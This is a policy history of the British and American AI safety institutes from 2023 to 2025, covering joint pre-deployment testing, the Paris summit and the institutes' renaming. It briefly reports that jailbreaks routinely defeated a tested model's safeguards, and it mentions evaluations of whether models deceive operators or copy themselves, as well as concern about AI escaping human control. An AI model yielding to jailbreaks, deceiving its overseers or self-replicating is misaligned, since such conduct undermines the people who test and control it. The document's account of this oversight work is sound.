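# AI safety policy in the United Kingdom and the United States since the 2024 US election

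## The two institutes and their joint work before the 2024 election

In November 2023, Britain and the United States each announced a government institute to test the most advanced artificial intelligence. The British AI Safety Institute (AISI) was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement and standards agency inside the US Department of Commerce. The two institutes agreed in April 2024 to work together, and by the end of that year they had jointly examined two models before their release, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI.

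Donald Trump won the US presidential election on 5 November 2024. Both institutes have since taken new names and remits, and the partnership has come under strain. How far the two governments have moved apart depends on whether one compares the institutes' work, the law, what each government says abroad, or who may test new models. The governments already differed on the law before the election, but they were close on most of the rest.

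### Frontier AI and the case for testing by governments

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the European Union applied the term "frontier AI" to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones at the time. A handful of companies, mostly American and Chinese, make these models. Because the standard rises as models improve, the models that the institutes tested in 2024 no longer meet it.

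The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives a working definition of an evaluation as a systematic assessment of a system's safety-relevant properties. These include how much a model helps someone planning a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how well its safeguards hold up, and whether it can deceive its operators or copy itself to other machines. Evaluators question the model, set it tasks on a computer, or try to talk it into answering requests it should refuse, but there is no pass mark. Pre-deployment testing is evaluation by an outside body before the model's release, while the developer can still strengthen a safeguard or postpone the launch.

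British ministers gave several reasons for testing AI models inside government. Developers tested their own models, but to no common standard, and outsiders could not check the results. Testers free of commercial pressure would help with both problems. Governments also needed to understand the technology before they could write sensible rules for it. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said in the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023) that nobody should rely on the companies to "mark their own homework". A private auditor could arguably meet most of these needs, but national security testing is harder to do outside government. To judge whether a model's advice on a pathogen would help someone build a weapon, a tester has to know which steps are difficult, and some of that knowledge is secret.

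The government also specified that AISI was not a regulator, would not certify any system as safe, and would take no responsibility for decisions to release one.

### Bletchley and the founding of the institutes

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Sunak's government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. Sunak announced its conversion into a permanent institute on 26 October 2023. His technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, explained the change to a House of Lords committee a week later in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023). Ministers and company heads met at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

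China signed the Bletchley Declaration, a broad statement of concern about frontier AI, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. On the second day of the summit, a smaller group that did not include China agreed to the UK government's statement *Safety Testing* (2023). The group consisted of ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. They agreed to collaborate on testing the next generation of models, before and after release, for dangers to national security, safety and society.

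One provision of the testing statement bears directly on the later dispute over British access to American models. Governments recognised that they had a growing role in ensuring outside evaluations of frontier models "developed within their countries", in collaboration with other governments where appropriate. Governments of countries where companies only deployed the models remained responsible for protecting their own citizens. Eight of the ten companies were American, and a ninth, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to Google. The US government therefore had the main responsibility for most frontier models. The provision recognised Britain's legitimate interest in those models but gave the British government no right to test them.

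Two days before the summit opened, President Joe Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which gave NIST 270 days to write guidelines for developing AI safely, procedures for red-teaming (testing in which people attack a system to find its flaws) and benchmarks for capabilities that could cause harm. The order's passages on this work do not mention an institute, but the Commerce Department announced one to support it the same week, in the press release *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023). Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, promised at Bletchley that the two institutes would work "in lockstep".

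Biden's order also required companies developing the most powerful models to give the federal government information on their training plans, on how they protected their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and on the results of their own red-team tests. Britain had no equivalent requirement. The duty rested on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Until the Commerce Department set a better threshold, it covered any model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations to train, or 10<sup>23</sup> if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The order did not oblige companies to let government testers examine their models. Trump repealed it in January 2025.

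### Money, staff and legal footing

Britain spent more than the United States. Besides the initial £100 million, Sunak's government promised to maintain the taskforce's 2024–25 funding level each year until the end of the decade, provided the institute could show that it still needed the money. Congress allotted US AISI up to $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year. The two sums are not strictly comparable, because the taskforce also had jobs besides safety research, and those stayed with the department when the institute split off, while US AISI could draw on the rest of NIST.

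AISI inherited the taskforce's research team and had more than 30 technical staff by May 2024, when it announced a second office, in San Francisco. US AISI had recently opened there too. Elizabeth Kelly was its director, and it recruited its leaders from universities, industry and government. It could also draw on a consortium of about 280 members, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024).

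Ministers created AISI, and the Commerce Department created US AISI in support of a presidential order. Neither institute was established by legislation, so a new minister or president could rename or redirect them without a vote in Parliament or Congress.

### The memorandum of April 2024 and the Seoul summit

Donelan and Raimondo signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024. According to the official summary, the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to:

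- develop a shared approach to evaluations, including methods, infrastructure and processes
- carry out at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model
- collaborate on technical safety research
- explore exchanges of staff
- share information across the whole range of their activities

Both governments also meant to seek similar partnerships elsewhere and to work with other countries on international standards for testing.

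The summary lists what the partners "intend" to do, and its only numerical target is a single joint test. That test was to be on a publicly accessible model, which is much less sensitive than an unreleased one. The promise to share information was subject to national law and contracts, which would include any agreement between an institute and a developer. A company that gave one institute access to a model therefore did not automatically give the other access. *Remarks by U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo* presents the memorandum as the start of a global network of government-backed scientific bodies working on AI safety.

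At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, the ten countries and the European Union that had backed the testing statement at Bletchley signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which committed them to launching an international network of publicly backed institutes. As the summit opened, Raimondo announced that the United States would bring the institutes together in the San Francisco area later that year. NIST's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* listed the gaps she wanted US AISI to help fill, including the lack of standard measures for frontier AI and weak coordination between countries. At this stage the two governments were taking similar public positions abroad.

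### How the institutes got access to models

Both institutes depended on voluntary access, meaning that developers let them test models without any legal obligation to grant or continue that access. In Britain, this began with a promise from the leading companies to the prime minister, Sunak, who announced in 2023 that they would give the taskforce "priority access" to their systems. The government then sought the same access for the institute. In a later account of its first products, UK AISI reported "real engagement" from the leading companies on pre-deployment testing. Those products also included Inspect, a free software library for running evaluations.

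US AISI announced its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company's memorandum set up a framework for the institute to receive major new models before and after their public release. The institute planned to work closely with AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, noted that the agreements were not legally binding, and OpenAI has since described its arrangements with both institutes as voluntary. By late 2024, neither government had a stronger claim than the other to see a new model, and either company could have stopped cooperating without breaking UK or US law.

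### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic released an upgraded version of its model Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024. Both institutes had tested it for a limited period before the release and had given Anthropic their initial findings. They published the results on 19 November, two weeks after the election, in a joint technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each institute ran its own tests, but they worked together on methods and on what the findings meant.

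The testers ran trial versions of each evaluation on a separate set of practice tasks. They read the results by hand, looking for faults in the set-up that might be limiting the model's performance, and fixed what they found before running the full tests. They compared the model with its June 2024 version and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent, meaning that it used software tools to act on a computer. The evaluators' software sent it a description of the task and the available tools. The model wrote out some reasoning and proposed a command. The software ran the command in an isolated virtual environment and sent the output back to the model with the record of earlier steps. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. The hacking tasks were "capture the flag" challenges, in which the agent has to find a hidden string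 of characters in a target system, so that a computer can score the attempt.

For hacking, both institutes reported Pass@10, the share of tasks that the model solved at least once in ten attempts. The measure is deliberately generous, because a real attacker can also try again. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>. A model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 65% of the time.

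The main findings below come from the technical report and its shorter companion, NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. Figures in brackets are for the best comparison model.

| Area | US AISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Multiple-choice questions on practical laboratory research: below human experts on three sets, level on one, slightly above on one | No published findings |
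| Hacking | 40 public challenges: 32.5% solved (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private: 90% of "technical non-expert" tasks solved (82%), 36% of "apprentice" tasks (29%) |
| Software and AI development | Public tasks in improving a machine-learning model, where 100% is the most that humans had achieved: 57% (48%) | Private tasks: 66% of software engineering (64%), 47% of general reasoning (35%) |
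| Safeguards | Public jailbreaks defeated them in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely defeated them |

In the hacking tests, the new model did slightly worse than the best comparison model on the American test and somewhat better on the British "apprentice" tasks. Each gap amounted to only one task, out of 40 in the American test and 14 in the British one, where it made a difference of seven percentage points. These gaps are too small to rank the models with confidence. A firmer British finding came from 17 simple tasks that involved exploiting a known kind of weakness, of which the new model solved 82% and its predecessor 59%. None of the models solved any of the three tasks that experts had rated as fit for a practitioner with at least three years' experience.

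AISI also tested what the model could do with human help. On a few tasks, its staff gave the agent hints or corrected it when it got stuck, to find the least help it needed to succeed. Automatic scoring misses what a model can do with help, and working with the model in this way is probably closer to how a criminal would use it.

In the biology tests, the set-up affected the results more than the choice of model did. US AISI used five question sets from LAB-Bench, a public benchmark with scores from PhD-level experts. On one set, 600 questions about reading and manipulating DNA and protein sequences, the model scored well below the experts without tools. It scored slightly above them when given a programming tool with standard bioinformatics software. The same tools made no clear difference to its answers on molecular cloning. The experts had also used tools, so the score with tools is the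 fairer comparison. Many earlier evaluations had tested models without tools, which here would have wrongly suggested that the model was far below expert level on the sequence questions.

The safeguard results were the clearest. Both institutes found that jailbreaks, which are inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse, worked against the version of the safeguards they tested. Earlier research had found the same weakness in other companies' models. The institutes added that developers have other ways to prevent misuse, and that countries, including Britain and the United States, differ on what counts as a harmful request.

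The test could not show whether the model was safe to release, and the institutes said so. It probably underestimated what the model could do, because the testers had little time and spent far less on each task than a human doing the work would have cost. Users willing to put in more time and money were likely to get more out of the model. Comparisons between models were also unreliable, because the testers had tuned their agents to work best with the two Claude models and did not adjust for what each model costs to run. The biology questions measured useful laboratory skills but not knowledge of biological weapons. US AISI suggested that studies of people doing real laboratory work with and without AI would be a better way to assess the danger. All the figures describe one version of one model in the autumn of 2024 and don't show what models can do today.

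### The o1 test and the first meeting of the network

The institutes repeated the exercise with OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024, and published an overview in NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. OpenAI acknowledged the tests in its own safety report on o1 but left out the results. Within about four months of the American agreements, both institutes had tested a major model from each of the two companies that signed them. The o1 overview came out after Trump's victory, in the last weeks of the Biden administration.

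The international network also held its first meeting in that period, in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024, with the United States as chair. Its initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Germany and Italy had signed at Seoul but were not among them.

Between October and November, three of the members, the American, British and Singaporean institutes, ran a trial in which they tested Llama 3.1 405B, a model whose weights Meta had made public, on three standard benchmarks, one of which covered fourteen languages. Their experts met weekly. NIST acknowledged that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell good models apart, but the institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together rather than to find new results. The trial also matched the April memorandum's promise of a joint exercise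 on a publicly accessible model, though the American and British institutes had already gone well beyond that promise with Claude.

### Differences that predate the election

The two institutes were close, but their governments had organised AI safety policy differently. Some of the differences between the two countries predate the Trump presidency, even though they look like results of it.

The two countries organised national security testing differently. AISI was to draw on Britain's defence and intelligence specialists for its own assessments of national security risks, while Biden's National Security Memorandum of October 2024 divided the task among agencies. As the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2024) summarised it, the Commerce Department became the government's main contact with AI developers for voluntary, unclassified testing before release. Most classified testing went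 to other agencies. The White House (2024) told the National Security Agency to build a capacity for classified tests of offensive cyber abilities and the Department of Energy to do the same for nuclear and radiological risks, both in coordination with US AISI. Agencies that tested AI systems had to send their results to US AISI within 30 days. This put US AISI at the centre of a larger system, but a British partner working with it alone was dealing with only part of the American testing effort.

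The other difference was in the law, where the United States was ahead. By the end of October 2024 companies had begun reporting their red-team results, training plans and large computing clusters to the Commerce Department under Biden's order, and in September the department had proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly. British law required no such reports. But the American requirement rested only on an executive order, while Britain's new government said it wanted a statute. In its manifesto for the July 2024 general election, Labour had promised "binding regulation" of the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. After winning, it said more cautiously in the King's Speech of 17 July, which set out its plans for legislation, that it would seek to establish "the appropriate legislation". No bill had appeared by the US election in November, and long delays followed.

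## The Paris summit and the repeal of the American safety order, January and February 2025

Donald Trump became president on 20 January 2025 and repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI the same day. Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States and Britain both declined to sign a declaration on AI that 58 other countries had accepted. The two governments seem to have objected to different things, and it is not clear that the American refusal caused the British one, although some observers concluded that Britain was now following Washington.

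### Trump's first orders on AI

Trump repealed Biden's AI order through Executive Order 14148 (Federal Register, 2025). The new order revoked more than 70 of Biden's orders and memoranda, on subjects from immigration to oil leases, and lists the AI order in a single line. In the preamble, Trump attacks diversity programmes, border policy and "climate extremism" but gives no reason for revoking the AI order.

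The repeal ended developers' duty to report to the Commerce Department. A later president could impose the duty again, because the Defense Production Act, which authorized it, remained in force. Britain had no such duty, so the repeal brought the two countries' policies closer on this point.

Much of what agencies had done under Biden's order survived for the time being. Trump told two of his policy directors to review those actions and rescind, replace or amend them "as appropriate", so nothing lapsed automatically. He also left Biden's national security memoranda in place and gave his national security adviser 45 days to review them and recommend which to rescind. One was the October 2024 memorandum that had put US AISI at the centre of the government's testing system. Another Biden order, on infrastructure for AI, stayed in force until July 2025, according to the notes to the US Code in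 Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*.

On 23 January Trump signed a second order, Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump gave his advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan to achieve this.

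The second order also specified how to review Biden's programme. The same advisers had to examine everything that agencies had done under the repealed order and identify whatever conflicted with the new policy. Agencies would then suspend, revise or rescind those measures, or propose to do so. If they could not do this immediately, they had to grant every exemption the existing rules allowed in the meantime. The White House budget office had 60 days to revise two memoranda on how federal agencies use and buy AI, but only "as necessary". Trump's order does not mention US AISI or the testing of models, and it does not identify which of Biden's policies were barriers to innovation. For the next six months, the order's goal and deadline made up most of American policy on frontier AI.

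### The legal footing of the American institute

Neither of Trump's orders abolished US AISI. As Meyer (2025) noted in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*, repealing Biden's order did not undo the institute's creation. The Commerce Department had set it up and could keep it. Both orders also did not change the legal powers of government departments.

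The institute did lose the presidential order that it existed to support. Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump* had reported before the inauguration that much of NIST's new direction on AI came from that order. The day after the repeal, Bloomberg Law's *Role of AI Safety Institute Uncertain After Trump Repeals EO* (2025) described the future of the institute, which had about 30 employees, as in doubt. The institute and its agreements with developers and with Britain arguably counted as actions taken under Biden's order, which would have put them within the review. They remained valid, but officials now had instructions to look for actions to remove.

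An act of Congress would have given the institute a firmer basis. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* described it as established only "on a temporary basis" and urged Congress to authorise it permanently, with proper funding and well-paid, nonpartisan technical staff. Some Republicans were sympathetic. Senator Mike Rounds, who co-led the Senate's AI caucus, had praised NIST's work as a service to the whole of government. Representative Jay Obernolte had sponsored a bill in the previous Congress to put the institute into law. He told a House committee on 5 February that supporters would try again, as Baksh (2025) reported in *Rep. Obernolte plans to reintroduce bill codifying AI Safety Institute at NIST*.

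Britain's AISI had no statute either, but the government was promising to make it a statutory body. A minister repeated this commitment in HM Treasury's *FST letter on AI governance*, which answered a question from a parliamentary debate on 14 January. The letter cited the April 2024 agreement with US AISI as a sign of British leadership.

By 20 February, after reports of a plan to dismiss up to 500 NIST staff, Meyer thought the American institute was "effectively done for". That forecast proved wrong, because the institute continued under another name.

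### From Bletchley to Paris

France hosted the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February, with India as co-host. It was the third in the series that Britain had begun at Bletchley. *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, contrasts the roughly 100 people from 30 countries at Bletchley with more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris. President Emmanuel Macron wanted to attract investment and announced commitments of €109 billion for AI in France. The number of governments present and the much wider agenda made it harder to agree on anything specific about frontier models.

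Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI risk researcher who attended, gave a harsher account in *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, written for the British defence think tank RUSI. Organisations that wanted to present work on security threats or companies' safety frameworks had to do so in hotels around the city. The first full *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley process, was given a back room. By this account, the host had moved the summit away from safety before Vice President JD Vance spoke, so the Trump administration was not solely responsible for the change.

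The American delegation fitted the new emphasis. Three sources told Reuters that it would include no technical staff from US AISI (*Trump's Paris AI summit delegation to not include AI Safety Institute staff*, 2025). The United States still chaired the international network of AI safety institutes at the time.

### What the declaration said and who signed it

The office of the Prime Minister of Canada published the declaration with its first list of signatories. Its full title was *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet*, and it set six priorities:

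- wider access to AI, to reduce digital divides
- AI that is open, inclusive, transparent, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy
- innovation without excessive concentration of the market
- good effects on jobs and labour markets
- AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet"
- closer international cooperation on governance

The practical measures were modest. Founding members launched a platform and incubator for AI in the public interest. The signatories welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, to be run with the International Energy Agency, and supported a network of observatories to study AI's effects on work. On governance, they reaffirmed plans that the UN General Assembly had already adopted for a global dialogue and a scientific panel.

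The summit statement covered safety in one short paragraph. The signatories commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments launched there and promised to keep addressing risks to "information integrity", meaning the reliability of what people read and see. The statement does not mention testing frontier models, the institutes or national security. At Bletchley, by contrast, governments had named cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular concern.

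The first list of signatories had 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* gives a later count of 61 countries and the same two bodies. China and India both signed. So did every initial member of the international network of institutes except Britain and the United States, the two that had done the most testing together. The first list also lacked Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, which had all taken part at Bletchley, but Britain and the United States were by far the most important absentees.

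### Vance's case against "excessive regulation"

Vance addressed the summit on 11 February. Near the start, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He said that the United States would keep its lead in AI and be the partner of choice for other countries, that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry "just as it's taking off", that American AI must stay free of ideological bias, and that the administration would make sure AI helped workers.

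He first argued that restricting AI now would favour the companies already in the lead, and that those companies were often the ones demanding rules. When a dominant company asks for safety regulation, he said, a government should ask whether the rule would serve the public or the company. He added that small firms faced endless legal bills under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and that some had blocked European users. He said America had kept its rules light and could expect more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028.

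The point about incumbents is a reasonable objection to rules with high fixed costs, which a large company can absorb and a start-up cannot. It is weaker against rules that apply only to the largest developers. Biden's main reporting threshold, for example, was so high that most of the burden fell on the incumbents. *Paris AI Summit misses opportunity for global AI governance*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, added that anyone worried about dominant companies should also want vigorous competition enforcement, and expressed doubt that the administration did. It also pointed out that the declaration called for avoiding market concentration.

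Vance did take some dangers seriously. He accused authoritarian regimes of stealing AI and using it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda, and he promised to work with allies to keep dangerous capabilities from adversaries. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher who was in Paris for a meeting on AI security, wrote in *Emergency blog post* that he found this part of the speech heartening. Vance's argument against regulation also didn't apply to the institutes' joint tests, since developers took part voluntarily. But his remark that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety" gave little encouragement to a body called the AI Safety Institute.

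He also warned foreign governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. His examples were European Union laws, but Tasioulas and colleagues thought he probably had Britain's Online Safety Act in mind as well.

### The reasons for refusing

Neither government explained at first why it had not signed, according to Business Recorder's *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration* (2025). The American reasons are known mainly from press reports. CSIS wrote that the United States reportedly disliked the declaration's emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the *Times* that Washington had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text omits existential risk but mentions the other two. These reports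 are consistent with the preamble to Executive Order 14148, issued three weeks earlier, which attacked diversity programmes and climate policy.

Later that day, a spokesman for the prime minister, Keir Starmer, said Britain had not signed because the declaration lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions" about national security (Press Association, *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*, LBC, 2025). Lord Vallance, a science minister, repeated both points in a written answer on 26 February (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Twycross (2025), a minister in the House of Lords, used almost the same words in a letter that July. All three also said that Britain agreed with much of the declaration or had no quarrel with France.

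Britain signed other agreements in Paris. The government named two at the time, on sustainability and cybersecurity, and Feryal Clark, the minister for AI, later named a third, on AI and the workforce. The first was probably the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which France launched with two UN agencies to better measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. The French Ministry of Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025) lists Britain, but not the United States, among ten supporting governments. The cybersecurity agreement was probably the joint risk analysis in *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk-based approach* (2025), from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency. It covers attacks on AI systems, such as those that exploit weaknesses in their components or supply chains, but not attacks carried out using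 AI.

The government denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," the spokesman said. The next morning Alex Norris, the communities minister, told Sky News that Britain did not make decisions by siding with the American administration, according to LBC's *Refusal to sign AI declaration was ‘based on what’s best’* (2025). Starmer had sent his technology secretary, Peter Kyle, to the summit instead of attending himself.

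### Did Britain follow the United States?

Tasioulas and his Oxford colleagues thought the British refusal appeared to come from "strategic alignment with the US" and an existing preference for lighter regulation than the European Union's. CSIS said the two countries refused "for very different reasons". Neither offered evidence from inside the British government. Tasioulas and his colleagues inferred a motive from the circumstances, and CSIS relied on the British government's own explanation and on reports of the American explanation.

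The circumstances give some support to the Oxford view. According to The Independent's *UK and US have refused to sign ‘inclusive’ AI declaration at summit*, reports that Britain would not sign came after the United States had reportedly objected to the wording. Britain also had reasons to avoid annoying Trump. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* reported that he had just decided to put tariffs on steel and aluminium, and that Britain was trying to stay on good terms with him while building closer ties with the European Union. UKAI, a British trade body for AI businesses, welcomed the refusal partly because it preserved opportunities to work with American partners.

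The official explanation was also rather thin. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on AI and society, found it hard to pinpoint what in the declaration the government disagreed with. Governments often sign non-binding statements that say less than they would like, and Britain, which agreed with most of this one, could presumably have signed it and published its reservations. The preference for lighter regulation does not explain the decision very well either, because the declaration would not have required Britain to regulate anything.

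Still, the British complaints were accurate. The declaration does not mention national security, and its passage on governance mostly refers to work elsewhere. Others who cared about safety had similar objections. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". A government that wanted a stronger statement on security could have refused to sign without prompting from Washington.

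The two sets of objections would also have required different changes to the text. Britain wanted more clarity on global governance, while the United States reportedly thought the declaration was already too multilateral. The United States also reportedly disliked the environmental language, but Britain supported a separate coalition on that subject, which would have been an odd choice for a government that had adopted the American position. Joining the coalition may, however, have been an easy way to reassure France, since it did not require Britain to break publicly with the United States on the main text.

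Clark's account is the most useful British evidence. In a written answer of 7 March, also on Parallel Parliament (2025), she said that Britain had "worked hard" to get wording that balanced opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part. If so, Britain was negotiating over its own concerns and not just waiting to see what the Americans did. She did not say which passages were in dispute or what Britain had proposed. On the day of the summit she had been vaguer, referring to areas "that we didn't quite agree with", as Figueiredo and Hersey (2025) reported in *UK just ‘didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*. Ministers repeated the official line over five months, but this adds little because they normally repeat an agreed explanation.

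Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The new name is consistent with the government's claim that it cared about security, but also with a wish to use language the Trump administration would prefer.

CSIS seems right that the two governments objected to different things. It is unclear whether Britain would still have refused to sign if the United States had signed. The American refusal meant that Britain would not be alone among its close allies in refusing, and signing would have separated it from Washington at an awkward time. This may plausibly have tipped the decision, but no published evidence establishes it. Drafts showing what Britain asked for, and when it decided to refuse, would be much better evidence than ministers' later statements.

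### The charge of lost credibility

Andrew Dudfield, head of AI at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, said in *UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility* (2025) that the government risked undercutting its "hard-won credibility" as a leader on safe and trustworthy AI. He was particularly worried about misinformation, and about leaving technology companies to decide how to define and label it. The law firm Pinsent Masons said others might see the refusal to sign as damaging Britain's leading role in international collaboration on AI.

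The diplomatic objection is the stronger of the two. The declaration's only promise on misinformation was to keep addressing it, so a British signature would have done little for Full Fact's cause. But Britain had started the summit series, and its influence depended partly on persuading other governments to sign statements that were also imperfect. By refusing to sign, it gave up some of its standing to complain when another country refused.

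In March, Clark was asked about the effect on Britain's international reputation. She did not assess the damage but said that Britain had worked closely with France throughout, had signed the other agreements and remained an "active and eager participant" in future summits. She also listed Britain's work through the G7, the G20, the OECD, the United Nations and the Council of Europe. When reporters had asked on the day whether the government was worried about upsetting France, the prime minister's spokesman had said no.

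The refusal did not interrupt technical work between Britain and the United States. After the summit, Ó hÉigeartaigh described their collaboration on testing frontier models before release as "ongoing" and hoped other allies could join it. He also thought narrow cooperation on the security of the most advanced models was more likely to win American support than another broad declaration, because it would not require the wide regulation that Vance had attacked.

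## New names and new remits for both institutes in 2025

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute three days after the Paris summit ended, and the United States renamed its own less than four months later. Both governments removed the word "safety" and put national security first, but the institutes' later work was only partly alike. Britain's AISI gave up research on bias but continued to study how AI systems might escape human control. The American CAISI began comparing American models with Chinese ones, and the Commerce Department also told it to defend American companies against foreign regulation.

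### The AI Security Institute

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name reflected a focus on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech.

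Ten days later, Kyle (2025), in *Letter AI Security Institute*, told Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, that his department was dealing with those subjects through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on reducing bias and discrimination in AI. The government was therefore still working on bias, but it had taken the subject away from the team that developers allowed to examine models before release. That team was probably the best placed to find bias in a model before the public used it.

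Kyle also gave the institute new work. A criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to study AI-enabled crime, including how to stop abusers from using AI to make sexual images of children. The institute would also work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre. Kyle told Onwurah that he had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", which brought Chinese models and models with public weights clearly within its remit.

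On the day of the renaming, the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services and scientific research. Although a separate unit of the department negotiated it, the agreement gave ministers an economic reason to stay on good terms with a company whose models AISI tests. Ministers said they wanted similar deals with other leading developers.

Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had concentrated on security from the start. Their account fits the tests it had published with its US counterpart. The joint report on Claude 3.5 Sonnet covered hacking, biology, software engineering and safeguards, but not bias. Critics saw a larger change. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* described a shift from building reliable and ethical AI systems to fighting crime and security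 threats. Commenters on the institute's LinkedIn page objected that safety also includes transparency, bias and responsible use.

The last paragraph of Kyle's letter is the best early evidence of how far the remit had narrowed. It suggests that he did not want the institute to study only criminals and hostile states. He cited the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 and its warning that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He wrote that the full extent of those risks was still unknown, but that Britain must not ignore them.

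### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced the American change on 3 June. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) is much more combative than the British announcement. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". This was an odd description of US AISI, which could not regulate anyone and tested models only when their developers agreed.

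Lutnick said CAISI would "evaluate and enhance" American innovation in commercial AI while making sure the systems met national security standards. It would be the industry's main contact in the federal government for testing and joint research. Despite the new language, the Department of Commerce kept much of the old institute. CAISI stayed inside NIST, continued to make voluntary agreements with developers, and led the government's unclassified evaluations of national security risks, as the Biden administration had wanted the old institute to do. The department also asked it to develop guidelines for securing AI systems and to help industry write voluntary standards.

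The larger additions concerned other countries. CAISI was to:

- compare the capabilities of American and "adversary" AI systems
- track the use of foreign AI and the state of international competition
- look for security flaws and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors, which are hidden ways to make a system misbehave
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments
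- help secure American "dominance" of international AI standards

Britain gave AISI no task comparable to CAISI's fourth. In principle, that task put CAISI at odds with the British government, which had promised binding rules for the companies, most of them American, that were developing the most powerful models.

Lutnick did not list any subjects that the American institute would drop, so the clearest sign is his department's instruction that evaluations should concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Mando Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer at the University of Nottingham, took this to mean that the administration regards other dangers as hypothetical. Rachovitsa's paper, *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, also reported that NIST had told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI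 safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them. The department's instruction does not strictly rule out research on loss of control, since an experiment can demonstrate that a model deceives its testers, but it gives cautious officials little reason to start any.

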